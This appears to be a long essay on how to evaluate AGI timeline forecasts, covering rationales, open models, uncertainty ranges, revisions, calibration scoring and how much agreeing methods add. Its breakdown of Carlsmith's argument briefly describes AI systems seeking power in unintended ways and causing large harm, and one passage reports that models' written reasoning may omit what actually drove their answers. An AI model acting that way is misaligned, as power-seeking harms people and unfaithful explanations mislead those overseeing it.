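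More work also goes into published AI forecasts than went into the tournament's rationales. Most of the rationales were a few sentences long, and the score was most useful for separating the weakest third from the rest. Nearly any forecast from a serious research group would score above that third. For example, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project both cite evidence and explain their reasoning, yet they disagree about whether superintelligence could arrive in 2027. The study is of little help in choosing between them.

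Presenting a forecast well also takes much less effort than it did in 2015. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a forecasting platform, shows participants how to use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to research a topic and improve the logical support for a rationale. This can improve a forecast if the research changes the forecaster's mind. But someone can also choose a number first and then have a chatbot supply base rates and caveats. The easier this is, the less readers can infer from those features about how much thought went into the forecast.

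When an AI system makes a forecast, its written reasons may not be what produced the number. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that models often leave out factors they used and sometimes settle on an answer before writing most of the reasoning. People also justify their conclusions after the fact. In both cases, a reader can check the facts and logic in the text, but the text may not show how the forecaster reached the answer. A fluent explanation therefore can't replace a track record of accurate forecasts, which AI systems can build quickly on short-range questions.

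### Forecasts that come without reasons

Forecasts often come without a rationale to examine. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, complained in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) that the field rewards accurate numbers and loses most of the knowledge behind them. When Good Judgment asked 50 superforecasters about the origins of Covid-19, it reported that they had used base rates and scientific evidence, but did not specify which. Other platforms show a crowd's combined probability above a mix of good and bad comments.

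Schwarz blames tournament incentives. Tournaments usually have at least 30 questions, because organizers need many results to tell who is skilled. A participant with a spare hour gains more by getting one more question roughly right than by writing a careful explanation of an answer that is already good. Schwarz once spent half a day on one question about a US Supreme Court case and was still finding ways to improve the answer. Few competitors would have time to do that for every question.

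FutureSearch builds a system that presents its reasons along with its forecasts, so Schwarz has a commercial interest in this argument. But Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster's newsletter, makes a similar point. It says that decision-makers struggle to use a lone probability because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. City officials who hear there is a 40 percent chance of AI replacing most office work by 2035 can't plan much with that number. If they also hear that the forecast depends mainly on whether AI becomes reliable enough to work without supervision, they at least know what to watch. The newsletter's writer expects AI forecasters to make such detailed answers affordable.

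One commenter on Schwarz's essay defended forecasts that consist only of numbers, arguing that rationales take time to write, that people happily use weather forecasts without knowing how meteorologists made them, and that a bare number can reveal a shift in opinion or a disagreement between two groups. The weather comparison holds only where forecasters have a good record, and nobody has one for AGI dates. But forecasts can reveal shifts and disagreements even without a record. For example, Metaculus's median date for AGI has moved much earlier since 2020, which shows that its users changed their minds, even if a reader doesn't trust the date.

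Schwarz would like people who disagree to write up their conclusions together, so that readers don't have to follow the whole debate. In a 2019 contest organized by Scott Alexander, eight pairs with opposing views tried this, and by Schwarz's count four reached a shared conclusion, including a pair that wrote about the economic effects of automation by AI. This is only modest evidence that the method can work, because people who volunteer for such a contest are probably easier to persuade than most.

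### Open models and code

A forecaster can go further than explaining the reasons in words and publish a model that other people can inspect and change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's analysis of the risk from AI by 2070 is a simple example. The Forecasting Research Institute lists its first four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

- Developers can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a reasonable cost: 65 percent.
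- They have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent.
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause very large harm, such as more than $1 trillion in damage: 65 percent.

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 percent. A reader who would give the third step 10 percent instead of 40 gets about 3 percent. Two people who disagree about the total can quickly find which step they disagree on, which is much harder with an essay that concludes the risk is "substantial".

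Schwarz argues that people debating AI risk use such models too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's 150-page report on the disagreement between worried experts and sceptical superforecasters barely mentioned the best-known models. Schwarz found only two references, both to one modeler's podcast appearance. Schwarz expects that the two sides would have moved closer together if they had worked from the models. Nobody has tested this, and the two sides might have entered different numbers and still disagreed.

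Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication, but the 40 percent is still a judgment, and publishing it doesn't make it more accurate. Schwarz quotes the forecaster Molly Hickman, who warns against relying too much on clever models: "Just because there's math doesn't make it right." A guess can be harder to spot in a model with thousands of lines of code than in a sentence, because the model's output looks like a calculation. Hickman still recommends building models, mainly because breaking a question into parts and putting numbers on them is good practice for the forecaster.

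Publishing data and code helps only if someone competent checks them. Grace could find Armstrong and Sotala's mistake because they had published their spreadsheet, but she found it only four years later. Public code also let outsiders criticize the model behind *AI 2027*.

A reader who can't program can still check whether the data and code are public, whether anyone else has run them, and whether the forecasters changed their numbers when critics found a real error. Counting known errors is a poor way to compare forecasters, because open work gives critics more to examine. A forecaster who publishes everything may have a longer list of corrections than one who publishes only a date.

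## How openly the forecast treats uncertainty

Readers can change the inputs of an open forecasting model and see how far the predicted date moves, but the range of dates it produces can still leave out a large source of uncertainty. AI forecasts are uncertain in three ways. Outcome uncertainty remains even when the forecaster understands the process perfectly, as with the toss of a fair coin. Input uncertainty is about the numbers a model starts from, such as a trend's growth rate. Model uncertainty is about whether the model describes the world correctly.

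### What a published range can leave out

The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project includes a model simple enough to work through by hand. It predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's estimates were that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain (the part of the speed-up above 1) doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers at a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives different dates:

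| Inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, based on the same staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible | Spring 2030 |

The range from late 2027 to spring 2030 reflects input uncertainty, but every row assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady pace until AI can do the whole job. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, worried that progress might slow if AI becomes more skilled without becoming more trustworthy. Running the calculation thousands of times with different inputs would not show whether that will happen. The formula also gives a single date for each set of inputs, so it does not account for outcome uncertainty from events such as a lucky discovery or a war that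 cuts off the supply of chips.

The group's full model is more elaborate but has the same limitation, so the group's members adjust its results by judgment. The model gave a 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after January 2035. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods had produced similar results.

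Within three months, METR's estimate implied a speed-up that was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland and Halstead had responded to their doubts about the model mainly by moving dates later, but progress then turned out faster than the model predicted. Projects tend to meet unexpected obstacles, but a model can also leave out shortcuts. Unless a forecaster knows which way a model is wrong, doubt about it should widen the range at both ends.

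Readers can get a rough idea of model uncertainty by comparing methods. In November, Lifland and colleagues matched their full model to METR's main finding and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and others gave dates up to mid-2028. The real uncertainty could be larger, because all the methods could share a mistake, such as relying too much on test scores.

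The conditions attached to a forecast can hide uncertainty too. Since August the group has assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45 percent.

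### What to look for

A careful forecaster gives a range with a stated probability as well as a central date, lists the assumptions behind the forecast, explains what evidence would change it, and dates and explains any revisions. Alexander does most of this in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. A reader who knew only the 2034 date couldn't tell whether he thought 2027 was a serious possibility.

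Alexander also explains what could make him wrong in each direction. AI might speed up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow it down. He allows for model uncertainty more explicitly than most forecasters do, since part of the probability he gives to dates after 2045 covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

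The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a good example of evidence that could change a forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that very fast progress might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. AI had not reached that level, although the length of the tasks it could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. These figures let readers see what had surprised Greenblatt and by how much.

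### Most likely year, median and average

A central date can be any of three statistics. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. The mean is the average of all the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. An invented AGI forecast shows how much they can differ:

| Arrival | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% |
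| 2029 | 12% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% |
| 2035–2044 | 15% |
| Later, around 2070 on average | 13% |

The mode is 2027, the median is 2029 and the mean is about 2036. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while being 75 percent sure that AGI will come later. If the last group of dates averaged 2150 instead of 2070, the mean would move to about 2046, but the mode and median would stay the same. If AGI might never arrive, the forecast has no meaningful mean date. For these reasons, forecasters usually report medians.

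The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the forecast's mode, the single most likely year. When it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

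When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast (the mode) with the new model's medians. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that AI would learn to code on its own in the 2030s instead of 2027. The new date came from a version of the model that used Lifland's estimates. In April 2025, his median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. In January 2026, his median for automated coding was early 2032. His estimate had therefore moved by about two years, much less than the article implied. The group called the comparison wrong but accepted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

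Scenarios can also make early dates look natural when the writer chooses the most likely outcome at every stage. Suppose a project has ten independent stages, and each has a 70 percent chance of taking one month and a 30 percent chance of taking six. The scenario would describe a project that takes ten months, but the chance of that is under 3 percent. The most likely total is 25 months, with three of the ten stages slow.

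### How the forecasts changed

The group's published medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Original forecasts |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Slower progress than in the scenario; corrections to the model |
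| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods using programmers' productivity and company revenue |

Then, in November 2026, METR's report led the group to move its dates much earlier. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

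A good explanation of a revision separates new data from new judgments, so that readers can accept one and still doubt the other. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly based on a measurement, as he now estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also judged that AI would need to master tasks that take humans one year instead of three, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

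Forecasters should also give their old numbers when they admit mistakes. In the 2026 Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that AI could handle software engineering tasks about 20 times as long when the results were easy and cheap to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long. The AI Futures Project's list of past medians is less complete. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he no longer remembered exactly why he had made two of the changes.

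A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, although a few in a row can be chance. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, with no recorded move to a later date. Since then it has moved in both directions. Zvi complained that many of the November 2026 revisions looked like corrections people should have made months earlier, because the AI companies had already been reporting a rapid pace.

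Forecasters can also revise too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a way to test for this. If someone starts with probability p and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). For a starting forecast of 30 percent, that is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30 percent to 60, then 20, then 70 has already reached 0.50. One such case could just reflect surprising news, but regularly exceeding the expected total by this much would show that the forecaster is overreacting.

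The width of a forecast's range can also change. The AI Futures Project expects to become more confident on average as data come in, but says that evidence for later dates could make it less confident. This is because growth in computing power and staff is expected to slow, so the same remaining progress would take more years.

### How to check a range

About 80 percent of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80 percent intervals. Most people's intervals are too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns that senior finance executives made over ten years. The actual return fell within the executives' 80 percent intervals only 36 percent of the time.

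A reader checking only a few intervals has to allow for luck. If someone gives ten perfectly calibrated 80 percent intervals on unrelated questions, six or fewer will contain the outcome about 12 percent of the time, and five or fewer about 3 percent of the time. Six hits out of ten is weak evidence of overconfidence, but four would be hard to put down to luck. If the intervals that missed were all too low, or all too high, the forecaster is probably biased as well as overconfident.

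Counting hits is not enough, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. A forecaster could even get exactly 80 percent by giving eight ranges that can't miss and two that can't hit. A better method, known as the interval score, penalizes both width and misses. For an 80 percent interval, it adds the width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Lower scores are better. Suppose an ability arrives in 2031:

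| 80 percent interval | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2029–2036 | 7 + 0 | 7 |
| 2027–2029 | 2 + (10 × 2) | 22 |
| 2026–2100 | 74 + 0 | 74 |

The widest range contained the right year but scored worst, because it gave readers almost no information. No one can score a vague statement such as "it could be soon, or it could take decades". A wide range can still be the honest answer when little is known, and it is better than false precision. But a forecaster deserves credit for it only if narrower ranges would have missed too often.

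AGI will arrive at most once, so readers can't test a forecaster's range for its arrival date against repeated outcomes. They can test the same forecaster's ranges for test scores or company revenue a year ahead. If those are consistently too narrow, the forecaster's ranges for 20 years ahead are probably too narrow as well.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experiments suggest that forecasters can admit uncertainty without losing much trust, especially if they express it as a numerical range. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, presented as a single number, a number with a range, or a number described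 in words as uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly in response to the verbal versions.

Those experiments were about existing facts. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested forecasts in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice and then predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. They rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving ranges or numerical probabilities, or for saying that one result was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave a certain answer.

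Earlier research had found that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people two invented financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. This result is compatible with those of Gaertig and Simmons if people accept a range or a probability but still take a probability near 0 or 100% as a sign that the adviser knows more.

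In Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), people acting as jurors initially found confident witnesses more believable. But when the jurors learned that a witness had been wrong about a detail, witnesses who had been confident about it lost more credibility than those who had expressed doubt. This may help explain why the newspapers treated the change in the *AI 2027* forecasts as a retreat, since many people had understood the title as a firm prediction.

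Words of doubt can also make readers more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves.

These experiments suggest that an AI forecaster can publish a numerical range without losing much trust, so fear of seeming weak is a poor reason to give only one date. However, none of them used forecasts about AI, and sports results are much easier to check than AGI dates. They measured how people react to uncertainty and didn't test whether forecasters who admit it are more accurate.

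### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Forecasters and public figures often give a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that these numbers look like measurements even when they are only guesses. If the two announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before worrying.

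They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, where physics and past observations both help, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. The third is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the debate that followed the persuasion tournament, the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptical group's.

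Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They argue that when a government restricts the release of AI models, it disadvantages people who would benefit from them and owes those people reasons they can examine. They don't object to academic research on extinction probabilities, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they wrote that estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. But they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and they think numbers are generally useful in forecasting. Narayanan himself advises LEAP.

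The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would apply to today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

The way forecasters average over their own uncertainty can change the answer. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent and argued that means are misleading when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 30 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the mean is about 10 percent. The mean is the relevant number for deciding whether to prepare, because it is the overall chance that the disaster happens, though Bates is right that a mean can hide how much it depends on one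 pessimistic possibility.

Alexander gives the best general defense of such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability is a clear way to say how strongly someone expects something, even an event that can happen only once. Critics accept probabilities for something like drawing a ball from an urn with known contents, but not for one-time events. Words are less clear than numbers, since "a small chance" could mean 1 percent to one person and 20 percent to another. A probability also doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. Someone can give heads a 50 percent chance for a fair coin, or for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and explain the difference separately. Skilled forecasters have also been well calibrated on elections and other one-time events.

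This reply refutes the claim that one-off events can't have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower. Forecasters become well calibrated on elections by forecasting many elections and other political events and learning the results, and nobody can build that kind of record on human extinction. Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable because people can see who is consistently right about AI progress. That works for progress, but in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk.

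A reader's comment at AI as Normal Technology raises a harder problem for the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, then critics of AI restrictions can't be confident that the restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Every policy, including doing nothing, depends on some view of how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unsupported estimate of "10 percent" should not persuade anybody. But officials still need to know whether their plan would make sense at 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and they can check this without believing any of the three estimates. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar planning for AGI, comparing it with a conflict over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for even if they consider it unlikely.

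### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

A probability such as "10 percent" doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scheme for stating both the probability and the strength of the evidence. Under its guidance note (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence in the finding increases with both ratings, and authors express it on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

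The IPCC uses a separate scale for likelihood, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" means at least 90 percent, and "more likely than not" means over 50 percent. IPCC authors mostly reserve these terms for findings in which they have high confidence. But Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, tested the terms in 24 countries and found that people often interpreted them as probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the definitions allow. People understood the statements better when the numbers appeared next to the words.

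The ratings below are one way to judge the November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Another assessor could reasonably rate it differently.

| Part of the forecast | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development at Anthropic has sped up | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| AI is the main cause | Limited to medium | Medium | Medium |
| A superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody slows development | Limited to medium | Low | Low |

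The first row rests on direct measurement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, and the company's co-founder agreed with many of their conclusions. The evidence isn't robust because it comes from one company and outsiders can't see the most important part. METR would not have been surprised by a pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The second row depends on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

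Zvi disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about the extrapolation added in the last row. Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on test scores implied.

The group calls its forecast "likely", a word the IPCC reserves for probabilities of at least 66 percent. Lifland's median of 2027 by itself supports only "more likely than not". In the IPCC's style, the forecast would read, "If nobody deliberately slows development, a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027 (over 50 percent, low confidence)."

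## How much several arguments add

In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast because three methods had given similar results. Agreement like this adds a lot of support unless one mistake could have skewed all three results, in which case it adds little.

### What independence is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some AI ability will arrive by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader then hears an argument based on evidence that would be twice as likely to turn up if the ability were going to arrive by then as if it weren't. The odds double to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Two more independent arguments of the same strength raise them to 4 to 9 and then 8 to 9, or 47 percent. But if the second and third arguments only repeat the first in different words, the reader's estimate should stay at 18 percent.

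Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed sources whose errors are correlated, and showed that a set of them is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of sources is equally correlated, the formula is:

Equivalent number of independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

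Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ. If each source has an average squared error of s², the average of n independent sources has one of s²/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)r, so a smaller number of independent sources would be as accurate as the n correlated ones.

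Ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred are worth 1.66 and no number of them can be worth more than 1.67. If the reader's three arguments had this correlation and their errors followed bell curves, they would be worth about 1.4 independent arguments and would raise the 10 percent chance to only 22 percent.

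Experts often agree this closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many advertising pages the magazine had sold in each of 14 years. The average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling.

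But those figures overstate the problem because they compare the experts' estimates instead of their errors. Good estimates of the same thing resemble each other partly because they are all close to the truth. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) used a better measure, which was where the true value fell within each expert's range of possibilities. His data cover 698 experts on 40 panels, who gave ranges for quantities whose true values later became known. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39, which would make ten of them worth roughly 2.2 independent experts.

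In Broomell and Budescu's model of why experts agree, the biggest influence on agreement was how closely the pieces of information the experts used were correlated with each other. Experts can therefore share errors without talking to one another. Careless experts disagree more because their answers contain more random error, so a low correlation between experts' answers isn't always a good sign.

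A less accurate source can be the more useful addition if it is less correlated with the existing sources. In a model by Robin Hogarth that Broomell and Budescu describe, the accuracy of a group's average depends as much on the correlation between members as on their individual accuracy. Suppose two forecasters' predictions each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with each other. Their average has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth, so the second forecaster adds very little. Replacing the second forecaster with one whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth but only 0.2 with the first forecaster's raises the average's correlation to 0.71.

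### Followers and critics

Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. But once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no further evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

Even if a follower rejects some of a guru's claims, their agreement with the rest may provide no evidence that those claims are true. Suppose the follower repeats 80 percent of the guru's claims and is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. The follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.8, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. Now suppose a critic accepts 80 percent of the guru's true claims but only 40 percent of the false ones. The critic's agreement doubles the odds.

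Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to add evidence. The expert can reach the conclusion separately, for example by running a different experiment. Or the expert can study the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first one missed, and find that none works. By this standard, someone who carefully checks METR's reasoning about Anthropic adds evidence even without collecting new data, while someone who only passes on METR's estimate does not.

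Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gave a qualified defense of counting heads. The principle can fail if people tend to follow leaders with a good record, because a large following is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. But an AI forecaster may also attract many followers by writing well. Coady also discusses information cascades, in which people go along with what others have chosen instead of relying on what they know themselves, so the opinion of a large crowd may depend on the first few people.

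### Whether three methods moved independently

Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They call these "independent methods" and say the consistent shift strengthens the evidence. Their main example of a computing-power model is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to judge how much computation AGI might need.

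| Method | Earlier central date | Later central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (HLMI) | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
| Metaculus (AGI) | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 |
| Computing-power models | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2030, in later analyses |

The methods do work differently. A survey has no formula, and a computing-power model doesn't ask for a show of hands. But they share much of what could have moved their dates:

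- Model releases. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after a major release. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, led many people to expect AGI sooner. It came out between the two surveys in the table.
- Trend data. The later computing-power dates came from putting newer figures into existing models. METR's measurements of task length also turn up in several places. The AI Futures Project built its original model on them, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when AI would reach eight hours on the same measure with 80 percent success, and their median answers were 2030, 2028 and 2037. If the measure is misleading, it could mislead all of them.
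- Published arguments and the people who make them. Sarma and colleagues say that there are few independent computing-power models or modelers, and that shared social networks can lead to "correlated errors". Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters that in 2023 gave AGI about a 28 percent chance by 2030. He also worked on *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's later forecasts. A reader who counts these as separate opinions is partly counting him several times.

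Sarma and colleagues also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which similarly concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They say it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both reports. The assessment therefore doesn't add a fourth measurement, though its agreement is worth something if its authors examined that evidence critically.

Nobody has measured how closely the errors of the three methods are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the three together would be as informative as 1.5 independent methods, and at 0.8, as about 1.2. Recent results suggest that the errors overlap. Experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

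The agreement still helps rule out explanations that apply to only one method. A survey's date can move because different people answered, and a few wealthy traders can move the price on a small market, but neither would explain why all three dates moved the same way. A shared cause isn't necessarily a fault either. AI did improve faster than many people had expected, and if all three forecasts responded to that, they provide good evidence, though only one piece of it between them.

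The convergence is therefore strong evidence that informed opinion has moved for a reason outside any single method. It adds much less to the case for a particular date, because all three methods could be wrong together if, for example, progress on tests turned out to be a poor guide to progress toward AGI. Epoch AI identifies disagreement on this point as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Sarma and colleagues give the shift toward earlier dates their top rating for robustness, which is meant to reflect both consistency and independence, but only its consistency merits that rating.

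Evidence from other fields also suggests caution about consensus. Cooke found that agreement among a panel's experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Panels that disagreed more about whether the true values were high or low tended to have better-calibrated members but larger errors in their average estimates. Agreement about the width of the ranges went with better calibration on panels that were accurate overall, and with worse calibration on panels that weren't. An outsider can't know beforehand whether a panel is accurate, and so can't tell whether this agreement is a good sign.

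### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Three independent arguments that each double the odds raise them as much as one argument that multiplies them by eight. But in practice people make different mistakes with each, and writers on reasoning disagree about which mistakes are worse.

Jonah Sinick used to look for a single strong argument for or against a claim, but came to believe that many weak ones generally give better predictions about human affairs (*Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*, 2013). For example, Sinick gave six reasons, none convincing alone, to think that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings: wealthier people tend to have studied such subjects, well-paid jobs use quantitative skills, the degree shows employers that someone is smart, mathematics teaches people to think, people say that studying these subjects raises earnings, and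 Sinick's friends think so too.

If the six reasons were independent and each doubled the odds, they would raise even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. But the first two may largely reflect the same fact about the job market, and Sinick's friends may have heard what everybody else says. If the correlation between the reasons were 0.6, the six would count as much as 1.5 independent ones, and the odds would be about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent.

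Sinick's approach helps with a common problem in AI forecasting. Forecasters can usually find a historical comparison that suits their view, such as the slow spread of electricity or the rapid spread of ChatGPT. In a follow-up, *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Sinick recommended using many unrelated comparisons instead of arguing about which one is correct. Sinick also conceded that relying on only a few weak arguments is worse than relying on one fairly strong one, and that people who look for one strong argument are generally better at noticing when they have seen a biased selection of evidence.

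The main objection to Sinick's approach is that weak arguments are easy to collect for a view one already favors. Wanting a conclusion to be true makes it easier to think of loose reasons for it, though not to prove it rigorously. The people around us also affect which arguments we hear. Suppose there are ten independent arguments that AGI will arrive by 2035 and ten that it won't, and each doubles the odds in its own direction, so that together they cancel out. Someone whose friends all work at AI companies might hear eight of the first kind and two of the second, and move from even odds to 64 to 1. Those ten arguments could all be sound and independent, and the estimate would still be wrong because it leaves out the ten this person never heard.

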